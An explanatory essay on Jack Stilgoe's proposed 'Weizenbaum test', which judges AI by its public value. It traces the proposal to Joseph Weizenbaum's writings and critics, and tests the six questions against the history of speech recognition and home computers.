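# Jack Stilgoe's "Weizenbaum test": judging AI by its public value

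## What does the Weizenbaum test ask?

The Weizenbaum test is a proposal to judge artificial intelligence (AI) technologies by their public value, meaning what they are worth to society as a whole, taking into account who benefits and who loses out. Jack Stilgoe, a science-policy scholar at University College London (UCL), proposed it in an August 2023 editorial in the journal *Science*, "We need a Weizenbaum test for AI". He offered it in place of the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell it from a human. He named it after Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and later became a fierce critic of his own field.

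### The test it would replace

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He dropped it because settling it by the ordinary use of the words "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he called absurd. His test replaced the question with a game for three players. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, who sit apart and are known only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. They type their answers so that their voices give nothing away. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

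Most people now have a simpler version in mind, with one person, one machine and an interrogator who must say which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that the interrogator knows one of the two is a machine, so a program that fools unsuspecting people, as ELIZA did, has not passed. It would have to withstand deliberate questioning over many trials. Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of answering correctly after five minutes, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Machines would therefore fool the interrogator in at least three games out of ten. These figures are part of his forecast, though people often treat them as the pass mark. A tester can change the length of the conversation or the required success rate without changing the test. Large language models, the technology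 behind today's chatbots, can now pass it, according to Gonçalves (2025) in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*.

On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Turing claimed only that we have good grounds to credit a machine with intelligence like ours if it can keep up such a conversation, and he left open whether other machines might be intelligent in other ways. Stilgoe wanted to examine what a machine is for, who owns it and what happens to the people who use it, none of which the game assesses.

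### Stilgoe and the debate of mid-2023

Stilgoe worked on other technologies before AI. According to the Centre for Climate Repair's *Jack Stilgoe* page, he worked on science policy at the Royal Society and the think tank Demos, wrote a book on geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate) and led a research project called Driverless Futures from 2019 to 2022. He specialises in responsible innovation, the study and practice of steering new technologies towards social goals while they are still in development. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) developed a framework for it, partly from the experience of a controversial geoengineering project. The framework has four dimensions: anticipation (thinking ahead about consequences), reflexivity (researchers examining their own assumptions), inclusion (letting outsiders into the discussion) and responsiveness (changing course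 in response to what researchers learn). The UK's research councils took up the framework. The editorial's questions about future generations and about who pays reflect the same approach.

AI was already front-page news when Stilgoe wrote about the test. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the Weizenbaum Institute's *Myths and Criticism of Artificial Intelligence* describes how fascination with the chatbot set off predictions that the technology would change or even revolutionise the future. Warnings of catastrophe soon followed. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured AI researchers, and the heads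 of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Eight days later, the UK government said it would host the first major global summit on AI safety.

On 14 June, at London Tech Week, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's public research funder, announced £31 million for Responsible AI UK, a consortium led by the University of Southampton, with Stilgoe in its leadership team. The consortium's head, Gopal Ramchurn, took a very different view from the extinction statement. In the University of Southampton's *UK plans to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023), he said that people had no need to fear AI, that "it won't threaten humanity", and that the important thing was to understand its effect on users, their rights and the wider society.

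That month, Stilgoe (2023) set out his own aims in an article on the coming summit. He began with a 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where leading biologists agreed guidelines for early genetic engineering after a year's moratorium on the research. Stilgoe objected that the people the guidelines would govern had also set the agenda, though scientists often remember the meeting as a milestone of self-restraint. He quoted Senator Ted Kennedy, who said at the time that "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private." A 2017 meeting on AI copied the Asilomar model. He thought it was more inclusive, but that its principles were weak and speculative and had since done little to make the technology more ethical.

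Stilgoe saw the same thing happening in 2023. Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and others had rung "important alarm bells", and he gave them credit for speaking up voluntarily. But to work out what to do next, he argued, governments needed to hear from the people likely to use AI and from those whose livelihoods it might disrupt. He noted that people in Silicon Valley tend to use "democratising" a technology to mean making it cheap and easy to use, whereas he meant letting people make decisions about it. A government that attended only to utopian dreams or to existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) would end up governing "an imaginary technology rather than a real one".

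The article is a short opinion piece, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The Asilomar history shows how experts can narrow a debate by setting its agenda. Stilgoe also claims that science-fiction scenarios had served as a "displacement activity" and kept policymakers from facing present harms, but he gives no evidence about what policymakers were neglecting. He was also recommending a course of action that his own programme had money to pursue, which he disclosed.

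The editorial appeared about two months later, and the technologist Ben Werdmuller linked to it on 11 August. Third Bit's *The Weizenbaum Test* is an unrelated proposal of 27 August, in which Greg Wilson asked whether lists of "ten things to read" about AI include anything specifically on ethics, privacy, liability or social responsibility.

### Two questions, then six

Stilgoe bases the test on two questions, "Is it good?" and "Do we need it?", which he took from Weizenbaum's texts of 1972 and 1978. Werdmuller (2023), in *We need a Weizenbaum test for AI*, quotes a passage in which Stilgoe calls them hard questions for computer science to answer. Stilgoe concedes that people could ask them about any technology, but says the speed, scope and stakes of innovation in AI make them more urgent there.

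Computer science would struggle here because a laboratory can measure how accurate a program is, but not whether the accuracy is worth having. For example, software that examines photographs of skin for signs of cancer might work well and still be unnecessary, if a few more dermatologists would do as much for the same money. A hospital with no dermatologist might need the software even if it is mediocre. Answering "Do we need it?" therefore means comparing the software with the alternatives, including leaving things as they are.

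The editorial breaks the matter down further. IGC Publishing's *Testing AI, Students, 3*, a blog post of December 2023, quotes its aim as judging the "public value of AI technologies" by their real-world implications, and lists six questions, which run roughly as follows:

1. Who will benefit?
2. Who will bear the costs?
3. What will it mean for future generations?
4. What will it do to economies, to international security and to people's sense of what it is to be human?
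5. Is it reversible?
6. What limits should society put on its use?

None of the six asks outright whether anybody needs the thing, so the list does not replace the shorter pair.

An answer about benefits has to name groups of people, because averages can hide differences between them. In *Weizenbaum's legacy in the era of public interest AI*, Gerdes (2024) cites the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini's example of existing skin cancer detection tools that do worse on darker skin because their developers trained them mainly on pictures of lighter skin. Useful evidence would show how well a tool performs for each group and where the money goes, for instance whether any savings reach patients or stay with the seller.

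An AI product can harm people who never chose it, such as a patient whose cancer the software misses or a clinic worker whose job it changes. Error rates and employment figures capture some of these harms. Gerdes argues for first-hand testimony as well, but explains that it is hard to get. Charities often speak for marginalised groups, and the patients who comment on medical AI often have a professional background in health care. People in difficult circumstances have more urgent things to do than attend a workshop on algorithms. A consultation that draws few complaints is therefore poor evidence that a system harms nobody.

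Evidence is thinnest on the effects on **future generations**. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, which examines formal procedures for predicting what an AI system will do to people, warns that long-term effects are difficult to measure in the short term and may be impossible to quantify at all. An assessor would have to judge from the history of comparable technologies and from early signs, such as whether trainee doctors who rely on the software still learn to evaluate moles by eye. The review also notes, as Stilgoe's list does not, that assessment can itself slow innovation or lead innovators to censor themselves. Later generations would suffer from that too.

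**Economies, security and being human.** This question has three parts, which call for different kinds of knowledge. Economists can track wages and productivity, and security specialists can study who might use a system for attacks. No statistic measures a people's sense of what it is to be human, and the argument about that is partly philosophical. Gerdes, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, holds that people work out who they are in dialogue with others who matter to them, and that an automatic therapist cannot fill that role. Gerdes also reports the contrary view of Caroline Bassett, who suggests that people who talked to ELIZA may have found a comfort in it that went beyond anything in its code. Interviews and surveys could show how often people find comfort in a machine, but not whether that comfort is a loss.

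**Reversibility.** The question is whether society could withdraw the technology if it turned out badly. Weizenbaum had already explained why this tends to get harder with time. In a passage that Gerdes quotes from his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that a computer becomes indispensable once it is so enmeshed in a structure that nobody can take it out "without fatally impairing the whole structure". He maintained that American banks and stock markets would not have collapsed if the computer had never arrived, but came to depend on it by building themselves around it. Evidence of reversibility includes whether the old procedure still exists, whether anyone remembers how to run it, and what going back would require. This also bears on "Do we need it?", which is best asked early because a technology that nobody needed at the start can become indispensable.

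**Limits.** This is the first question on the list that calls for a decision rather than a prediction. Findings about benefits, costs and reversibility would inform the decision, which need not be a plain yes or no. A health service might allow the skin-cancer software as a second opinion but forbid its use to turn patients away.

A later scheme for medicine ties questions of this type to particular evidence. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a 2026 paper on clinical AI, lists five questions to ask about a specific deployment: what its purpose is, how it distributes benefits and burdens, whom it excludes, whether people have a meaningful choice and can contest its results, and when its permission comes up for renewal. For each question, it sets out minimum evidence and warning signs. The paper presents the scheme as a diagnostic aid and does not claim to have validated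 it, so it shows how to ask such questions but does not yet establish that asking them this way leads to better decisions.

### How the two tests differ

The Turing test judges a machine's behaviour, regardless of its owner, price or purpose. Stilgoe's questions apply to a technology's place in society, so the same program could come out well in one use and badly in another. A chatbot that helps adults practise a foreign language raises different questions about cost and reversibility from those it would raise if it replaced a school's counsellor. Stilgoe's questions also apply to systems that the Turing test cannot assess. Software that sorts photographs of moles cannot hold a conversation, so a test of conversation would not help a hospital decide whether to buy it.

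Turing's judge is an average interrogator who needs no expertise and has nothing at stake. The six questions, as IGC Publishing lists them, don't specify a judge. The June article on the summit is the best guide to whom Stilgoe had in mind, which was researchers from many disciplines, the public, and above all the people whose lives the technology will alter. These judges are included because they have interests of their own, and they are likely to disagree. For example, a warehouse worker and a warehouse owner may accept the same facts about a robot and still differ over whether it is good.

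The two also produce different kinds of results. Turing's game measures the share of interrogators who identify the machine correctly, and anyone can repeat the trial and compare results. Stilgoe's questions produce a reasoned judgement about whether to go ahead and on what terms, without a score, which is why IGC Publishing objects to calling them a test. That judgement may also need revising. A program that passed the imitation game would presumably pass it again a few days later, but the answer about who bears the costs can change when a hospital cuts the staff who used to check the software's work. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* accounts for this by recommending that assessors apply its questions before deployment, again at set intervals, and whenever the system or the conditions of its use change materially.

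## What did Weizenbaum himself argue?

Weizenbaum, a professor of computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that his colleagues asked whether a machine would work but not whether anyone needed it. He said this partly because of the public's reaction to ELIZA.

### ELIZA and its users

Weizenbaum (1966) explained how his program ELIZA worked. It searched each typed sentence for keywords. A keyword triggered one rule for breaking up the sentence and another for building a reply from some of the pieces. For example, when a user typed "my boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA answered "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". It had found the word "my", kept what followed, and swapped "my" and "me" for "your" and "you", all without understanding the sentence. If it found no keyword, it gave a stock reply.

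In its best-known version, ELIZA played a Rogerian psychotherapist, who keeps patients talking by reflecting their statements back to them. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, quotes Weizenbaum's reason for choosing this role. A psychiatrist can ask a patient about the San Francisco fishing fleet without seeming ignorant, so the program's ignorance would not give it away. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people and machines converse, and never set out to build a chatbot.

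Users took ELIZA for much more. According to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*, Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The University of St Andrews lecture slide *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists two more reactions that shocked him: therapists suggested automating therapy, and some people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. Enthusiasts wrote in a psychiatric journal that one computer system might handle several hundred patients an hour. The tendency to credit a simple program with human understanding is now called the ELIZA effect.

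In 1966 Weizenbaum expected the program to lose its magic once people learned how it worked. Ten years later he wrote that brief contact with it "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Sunday, 8th March 2026*). The secretary story, which he retold for the rest of his life, is an anecdote and cannot show how common such reactions were, but it suggests that knowing how a program works is a weak defence against them.

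Weizenbaum was already worried about computers before ELIZA became famous. The historian Zachary Loeb points to a 1965 symposium where Weizenbaum called computers potentially dangerous and urged his profession to learn to say "I will not do this".

### The 1972 paper

Weizenbaum (1972) began *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* by mocking essays with titles like his own. Such essays list the good things computers have done, mention some dangers, offer assurances that technology can fix them and end with a request for more research money. He thought the computer had so far changed society much less than the press claimed. Airline reservation systems and computerised hospitals, for instance, served mainly the affluent.

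Weizenbaum expected the side effects to matter far more than the direct ones, and used the microscope to explain why. When it appeared in the seventeenth century, most people saw disease as a punishment from God, and bleeding served partly as penance. The microscope let people see microorganisms, which opened the way to the germ theory of disease. It also led people to think that living things form a continuous chain, an idea Weizenbaum considered a precondition for Darwin's theory. Both ideas changed how people saw themselves and weakened the Church. He said these changes might have been impossible without the microscope, though he did not say it caused them alone.

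Weizenbaum remarked that nobody in the mid-seventeenth century could have foreseen how the microscope would change people's self-image. An assessment at the time would therefore have missed nearly everything that made it important. He thought the computer was different because people could see this side effect as it happened. Academics, industrialists and journalists were already arguing over whether the brain was "merely a meat machine".

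Weizenbaum blamed the "meat machine" idea on a confusion between making something work and understanding it. He compared the builders of language programs to engineers who get a machine to ride a bicycle by rules of thumb, such as shifting its weight when it tips. Linguists such as Noam Chomsky were looking for the equivalent of the equations that every cyclist must satisfy, whether or not the cyclist knows them. Weizenbaum expected the rules of thumb to produce results, and wrote that physicians and chemists might converse with computers in ordinary language by the end of the 1970s. He worried that people would then conclude that the machine had captured something of the essence of being human.

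Stilgoe's two short questions come from the next step in Weizenbaum's argument. Weizenbaum wrote that people rightly sense that large data banks threaten them, but they let technologists frame the problem. "Do we need these things?" becomes a question about what electronics will make them safe, and "is it good?" becomes "will it work?" Both new questions assume that somebody will build the technology. A committee on data-bank safety can recommend better security, but it can't recommend doing without the data bank. As The New Republic recounts, Weizenbaum was still asking "Do we need this?" two months before he died in 2008. He put the question to a panel at Davos that included the founders of LinkedIn and Second Life, and the moderator took him to mean that he personally didn't need it.

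The paper then discusses who is responsible for a computer's results. Weizenbaum did not object here to programs such as Dendral, which interpreted chemical data using explicit theories, because a chemist who disagreed with its result could say which theory was wrong. He contrasted it with the huge programs that governments and armies relied on, including target-selection systems in Vietnam. Teams pieced these together over many years, and most of the programmers had moved on by the time the systems came into use. No one person could then explain how the systems reached a result, and people avoided changing them much for fear of breaking them. Officials still believed that they made the decisions, but in practice nobody took responsibility for "what the machine says".

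Weizenbaum's father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine its author and disagree. He thought the Pentagon's computer systems had, in effect, no authors. They could also outlast everyone who might have objected to them. People die, so each generation has to relearn and filter what it inherits, but a computer system that people depend on and cannot modify keeps growing. The questions about reversibility and future generations are connected because a society that cannot withdraw a system passes on its built-in judgements to its children.

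Weizenbaum asked whether only governments and very large corporations would be able to use giant computer systems, and whether they would use them mainly against people. He considered it an evasion to reply that such systems were inevitable. In his view, anyone who said this either believed that society had already lost control of its technology or was relying on the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will", which he called thoroughly immoral. He did not claim that the systems were necessarily evil.

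Calling the excuse immoral does not show that it is false. If one engineer refuses and another takes the job, the system still gets built, and Weizenbaum did not explain how individual refusals would together change the outcome. He closed by asking "what shall I be?" rather than "what shall I do?", which suggests that he cared about the engineer's integrity as well as the result.

Weizenbaum also asked computer scientists to be modest. He argued that most of the harm computers could do came from the powers people attributed to them, and that the public learned of those powers from the profession's publicity. He told his colleagues to state the limits of their systems plainly, citing a programming error in September 1971 that had destroyed 117 weather balloons at once. A similar mistake in a military system could launch missiles, and he thought that risk should also limit the work computer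 scientists took on.

### Five questions and six

Six years later, Weizenbaum published "Once more, a computer revolution" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. It ended with five questions that he said "are almost never asked" about new developments in computing. Roughly Daily's *On the one hand the computer makes it possible in principle* reproduces them. The table sets them beside the six questions from Stilgoe's editorial, as listed by IGC Publishing. The wording is condensed, and the rows follow Stilgoe's order.

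| Weizenbaum, 1978 | Stilgoe, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Who benefits from technological progress, and who are its victims? | Who will benefit? Who will bear the costs? |
| Will our children be able to live with the world we are building? | What will it mean for future generations? |
| What does the computer do to economies and war potential, and to people's self-image and dignity? | What will it do to economies, international security and the sense of being human? |
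| What irreversible forces does the worship of high technology set in motion? | Is it reversible? |
| What limits should the people, and especially scientists and engineers, set on computing in human affairs? | What limits should society put on its use? |

Weizenbaum's question about beneficiaries and victims becomes two questions in Stilgoe's list, and the other four correspond one to one, but the changes in wording matter. Stilgoe replaces "victims", who are people, with "costs", which can be sums of money and are easier to weigh against benefits. Weizenbaum traced irreversible forces to an attitude, the worship of technology, whereas an assessor using Stilgoe's list can investigate whether a hospital could go back to working without a particular program. Weizenbaum was asking about the computer in general and society's faith in it. Stilgoe's questions apply to one technology at a time,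 which makes them easier to use but less radical, because an assessor can approve one product after another without ever examining that faith.

### What the test leaves out

In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that nobody should give computers "tasks that demand wisdom", since nobody knew how to make them wise. According to *A Computer and Its Man*, RAND's review of the book, he wrote it to show that computers ought not to do certain things and that researchers ought not to do certain kinds of research.

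Weizenbaum's main example was psychotherapy, and he explained his objection most clearly in a reply to a critic, *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976). Supporters of machine therapy thought it would be hard to object if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what was sacrificed for the cure. He accepted that surgeons have to keep some distance from a patient to cut, but argued that nobody should lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. He feared that therapy by computer would necessarily do so.

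His argument was meant to hold even if computers became highly intelligent. In the same reply, he repeated his book's statement that he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could attain. But he argued that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns, because it would learn about the world without growing up as a human being.

The Weizenbaum test has no such list of forbidden tasks. An assessor using Stilgoe's questions on a therapy chatbot would find out who gains from it, what they give up for it and what other help they could get. The assessor might then approve it for a town with no therapists. Weizenbaum would have refused, because he thought the damage to people's idea of themselves outweighed any cure. Stilgoe includes that concern in his fourth question, but as one consideration among several.

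Weizenbaum and Stilgoe also differ over who should act. Weizenbaum appealed mostly to the conscience of the individual scientist, who should "learn to say 'No!'" Stilgoe wants governments to involve the people a technology will affect. This is a difference of emphasis, since Weizenbaum named "the people generally" before scientists in his 1978 question about limits, and he told McCarthy that people don't need experts to guide them on moral questions. But he didn't describe a procedure for the public to make decisions.

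### The critics of 1976

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", attacked the book in several reviews. He reduced it to five points, and Weizenbaum accepted one of them, that there are tasks computers should not do. Weizenbaum argued that any single way of seeing the world, whether scientific, religious or political, becomes impoverished when people take it for the only legitimate one. He denied having said that computers could never reason as powerfully as people, or that science had led people to a wrong view of life. He also objected to McCarthy's repeated charge that the book came out of "new left" ideology, which he compared to calling someone a "commie".

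McCarthy made a better argument in a January 1977 review for *Physics Today*. He thought it pointless to ask the public to debate computer psychiatry while no program could do it. Once such questions became concrete, he wanted people to discuss them in terms of costs and benefits, whereas Weizenbaum had called some applications "obscene". Stilgoe's list is closer to McCarthy than to Weizenbaum on how to judge applications. Weizenbaum had the stronger case on timing, because computers become indispensable so quickly. The physicist Daniel Greenberger (1977), in *Book-review complaint*, protested that the magazine should never have given the book to someone whose work it criticised.

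Benjamin Kuipers, another AI researcher, agreed that the book raised important concerns, but found that its "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against the field obscured them. He thought the personal attacks distracted readers from the book's more valuable abstract points.

The most searching response came from another Stanford computer scientist, Buchanan (1976), whose *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* restated the book as a short argument: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and computers can never fully understand human problems, so it is wrong to give computers tasks that require such understanding. Buchanan questioned the first premise, because a society sometimes wants to treat people as anonymous units, as it does when they vote. He also found Weizenbaum's guidelines for research too vague to apply. Weizenbaum wanted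 scientists to renounce projects with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects, but Buchanan objected that almost any research interesting enough to matter in the next century would have side effects that nobody could foresee.

Buchanan's objection to conscience as a standard was more damaging. He wrote that nobody knows what another person's inner voice says, so it is little comfort that a scientist has consulted it. He was especially troubled by Weizenbaum's comments on the proposed moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments before the Asilomar meeting. Weizenbaum had asked why the biologists felt they had to give a reason at all. Buchanan replied that the public and its legislators could never make informed decisions if scientists kept their reasons to themselves. Almost half a century later, Stilgoe criticised the same episode from the opposite side to Weizenbaum. He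 wanted more people to take part in the argument, which means giving them reasons.

Buchanan preferred the approach of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who proposed giving people and computers only the work that belongs to each. In practice this meant building programs that can show their reasoning, so that a manager can understand a decision, override it and accept responsibility for it. This would partly answer the 1972 complaint about systems without authors, but it would not help anyone decide whether to have the system at all.

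Weizenbaum never gave Buchanan a full answer. Weizenbaum (1976) emailed him that September to say the review had not offended him and was deep enough to need a careful reply, which he had no time to write. Some of the criticism has lasted. Sarasin (2022) reread the book more than forty years after it first appeared in German and found it backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory.

### The circle around Lewis Mumford

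Loeb argues that Weizenbaum belonged to a "community of criticism", though writers often portray him as a lone prophet. Loeb bases this on Weizenbaum's letters to Lewis Mumford, an American writer on cities and technology. Mumford had warned of a "myth of the machine", the faith that science and technology would solve every human problem. Weizenbaum borrowed the phrase in 1972 for the passage that contains "Do we need these things?" Mumford later read the whole manuscript of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in which Weizenbaum also acknowledged Hannah Arendt, Jacques Ellul, Theodore Roszak and other critics of technological society. McCarthy once complained that Weizenbaum had picked up his writing style from Mumford. Weizenbaum looked pleased, which puzzled McCarthy.

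The letters show only one side of the exchange because Mumford's replies have not survived, but Weizenbaum's published work clearly draws on earlier critics. Their influence helps explain why Stilgoe's questions suit any technology, since much of the thinking behind them came from people who had worried about industry, cities and weapons well before AI.

Mumford had persuaded Weizenbaum that it would matter if a member of the scientific establishment repeated what humanists "have been shouting for ages". Weizenbaum's book had a limited effect on that establishment. In March 1976 he wrote to Mumford that many colleagues had thanked him for the book and told him they shared his concerns. They had not said so in public, and it saddened him that they still would not.

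## Can six open questions serve as a test?

Stilgoe's editorial drew little direct response. Werdmuller posted a link and a quotation without comment. The most detailed reply was a critical blog post from IGC Publishing that December.

Scholars with similar concerns seem not to have taken up Stilgoe's test. Gerdes revived Weizenbaum's ideas for "public interest AI" a year later, but the paper's forty references do not include the editorial. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), a debate between four groups of researchers, does not include it among its 89 references either. In one contribution, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman ask what kind of AI tools scientists want in the long run. They answer that people should keep choosing which problems to study, however capable the systems become. Their question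 is close to Stilgoe's "Do we need it?", though they do not use his test.

### The case against calling it a test

IGC Publishing argues that the six questions are too open-ended, and their possible answers too varied, to meet the Merriam-Webster definition of a test, which includes a procedure leading to "acceptance or rejection". Unlike projects or more holistic assessment, it says, a test measures specific properties against an objective standard. Stilgoe offers no grading scale or reference answers, so an assessor has to judge subjectively both what the right answer would be and how a particular system measures up to it. Different people will reach different results on the same system, which in IGC Publishing's view makes the test useless. The questions also rest on unexamined moral premises. IGC Publishing accepts that they are worth asking in a discussion of AI policy, but holds that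 evaluating a technology requires something rigorous, replicable and free of moral judgement.

The dispute over the word "test" matters least. The definition the post quotes also includes "a critical examination, observation, or evaluation", and Stilgoe's proposal fits at least that part of it.

Requiring a test to be free of moral judgements would rule out any assessment of public value. If a trial shows that a drug prevents ten strokes for every serious bleed it causes, somebody still has to decide whether that benefit justifies the harm. Assessors can, however, state their premises so that critics can examine them. They might say, for example, that they will count a loss to poor patients more heavily than an equal saving to the hospital.

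It is also unreasonable to expect reference answers to these questions. "Who will benefit?" has no correct answer in advance, and answering "What limits should society put on its use?" means making the decision itself. Even the question about reversibility, where "yes" looks like the right answer, has exceptions. The smallpox vaccine eradicated the disease permanently, and nobody considers that a fault.

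Fixed procedures could meet much of the rest of the complaint. Before looking at any product, a hospital could decide what evidence it wants on each question and which findings would rule a product out, such as a much higher rate of missed cancers on dark skin. It could name the judges, publish their reasons and give the same evidence to a second panel. If the panels disagreed, their reasons would show whether they differed about the facts, which more research might settle, or about how much the facts mattered. Examiners mark essays in much the same way. Gerdes wants researchers to document and compare projects that have brought lasting improvements for marginalised groups. Judges could then compare new cases with past ones.

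None of this shows how a panel should combine six answers into one decision, for instance when a technology helps many people slightly and harms a few people badly. IGC Publishing is right that the questions won't settle such a case, though they wouldn't settle a government's budget either. A good procedure still makes clear who made the choice and why.

### Speech recognition, then and now

In his 1972 paper, Weizenbaum asked whether people would use speech recognition mainly to spy on private communications, a forecast specific enough to check. The six questions would have had different answers in the 1970s than they do now.

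**Who benefits?** In a January 1974 report for the Pentagon's research agency, Rein Turn pointed out that people can speak to a computer while moving about or in total darkness, and that any telephone could become a terminal. Weizenbaum doubted that many people would gain. A University of St Andrews lecture slide on his objections lists the worry that a system might cost too much even for a large hospital, while the Navy might use it to control ships by voice. He was wrong about the cost, since ordinary phones now take dictation and deaf people can read live captions. Even Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who argue in the debate published by Binz and colleagues that scientists misuse and overhype language models, accept that the models may be adequate for automatic transcription.

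**Who bears the costs?** Weizenbaum expected the costs of speech recognition to fall on people whose phone calls others wanted to monitor. In his 1976 reply to McCarthy, he cited a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic eavesdropping service, was intercepting virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages leaving the country and sorting them by computer. He inferred that the agency left out telephone calls only because computers could not yet recognise speech.

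Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden later confirmed much of this fear. According to ZNetwork's *The Computers Are Listening*, the agency introduced RHINEHART, its first tool for searching huge amounts of speech by keyword, in 2004. The journalist Dan Froomkin, quoted by Common Dreams (2015), explained that the NSA could listen to only a tiny share of international calls when people had to do the listening, and that software removed that limit. But The Intercept (2015) could not establish whether the agency was transcribing Americans' calls, because the documents described the software's abilities but not how much the agency used it, and officials refused to discuss it. So 43 years after Weizenbaum raised the question, the public still could not tell whom the technology was harming.

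**What about economies, security and being human?** Speech recognition barely worked in 1972, so nobody could measure its economic effects. Its military purpose was easier to see. Weizenbaum wrote in his book that the project's chief sponsor saw it as a long step towards "a fully automated battlefield". McCarthy accused him of saying that the Defense Department funded the work to snoop on calls. Weizenbaum objected that he had only predicted that large organisations would use it that way. The effect on people's sense of themselves was harder to foresee. ELIZA's users had to type, and picturing speech recognition as part of a talking companion would have taken some imagination. The New Republic recounts that a few days after ChatGPT gained a voice mode in September 2023, OpenAI's head of safety posted about having an emotional, personal conversation with it.

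**Is it reversible, and what will it mean for future generations?** In 1972 the sponsor could have stopped the work by ending its funding. By 2015 both commercial products and the NSA's systems had improved so much that giving up one would not have removed the other. A government can still forbid its agencies to transcribe calls, so that use is reversible even if the technology is not. Later governments will still inherit the capability. In Stanford CIS's *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text*, the civil liberties lawyer Jennifer Granick says that "the economics of surveillance have totally changed". She warns that the authorities would be able to transcribe and search all American phone calls, even if they were not doing so at the time.

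**What limits should society set?** Weizenbaum wanted computer scientists to consider refusing the work. If they had all refused, deaf people would have no live captions. Approving the technology for its convenience, however, would have done nothing about the NSA. A narrower rule, such as requiring a warrant before a machine may listen to a call, could have protected callers without stopping the research. Legislators could have written it in 1972 without foreseeing dictation or chatbots, because it covers one use that people already had reason to fear.

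Whether spying became the *main* use of speech recognition depends on whether one counts users or conversations. Most users are not spying on anyone, but nobody outside the agencies knows how many conversations their computers process. Weizenbaum identified a real danger and the technical obstacle that was holding it back, but he was much worse at judging what else people might do with the technology.

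### The home computer

Weizenbaum did worse with home computers. A blog post named after his 1978 essay, *Once More—A Computer Revolution*, quotes him asking whether they would become as pervasive as television sets and replying, "The answer almost certainly is no." He had noticed that enthusiasts always pictured a middle-class home, with a robot to clean the wall-to-wall carpet and a computer to help "the mother" pay the telephone bill. His observation answered the question "Who will benefit?" with a fair criticism of the advertised uses, but it did little to predict the uses that eventually made people buy computers.

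McCarthy had predicted the opposite two years earlier. In *Home Computer Terminals* (1976), he expected home terminals to change personal business within twenty years as much as the car had changed travel. He thought the change would come from the information services on the computers they connected to, not from the terminals themselves. This fairly describes what the internet later did.

Weizenbaum's forecast looked right for years. Compute! (1985) reported that five million homes had computers but only a minority used them every day. It counted three false starts for the home computer revolution and predicted it would be a long time before computers became a way of life like telephones or television. Someone assessing the forecast after seven years would have had good reason to keep it.

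Weizenbaum's speech recognition forecast extended an existing practice. The NSA was already reading other people's messages and had an obvious use for software that could recognise speech. The home computer's future, by contrast, depended on services that hardly anyone had used. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that an assessor should trust a forecast more when it names an organisation that already wants to do what is predicted and can say what is stopping it.

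Weizenbaum's 1978 essay held up better on culture than on sales. He recalled that Herbert Hoover, as Secretary of Commerce, had expected radio to bring Americans great literature and drama, and that others later hoped for the same from television. He wrote that the technology had spread further than they had dreamed, but that the cultural hopes had come to nothing. Someone can therefore correctly forecast how many people will own a device without knowing how much good it will do them.

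One way to address these difficulties is to ask the six questions repeatedly, as the scheme for clinical AI already recommends for its own questions. For example, the arrival of software that could do the work of human listeners would have been a good reason to reassess telephone surveillance in 2004. Weizenbaum's point about dependence limits this remedy, because a problem found late may be too hard to undo.

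Secrecy further limits the test, because repeated reviews work only if somebody has a duty to tell the reviewers what has changed. The Snowden documents led to several detailed official reviews of NSA surveillance, including those by a presidential review group and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. In a second article, The Intercept (2015) noted that neither body's reports mentioned speech recognition. The technology appeared in the secret budget that Congress received each year, but the reporters found no clear sign that anyone there had noticed. Granick asked how the public would know if the agency changed its policy.

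### Who should answer?

Stilgoe's later writing suggests who might sit on the panels. In *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help* (2024), he turned to citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen largely by lot study a public question, discuss it and make recommendations.

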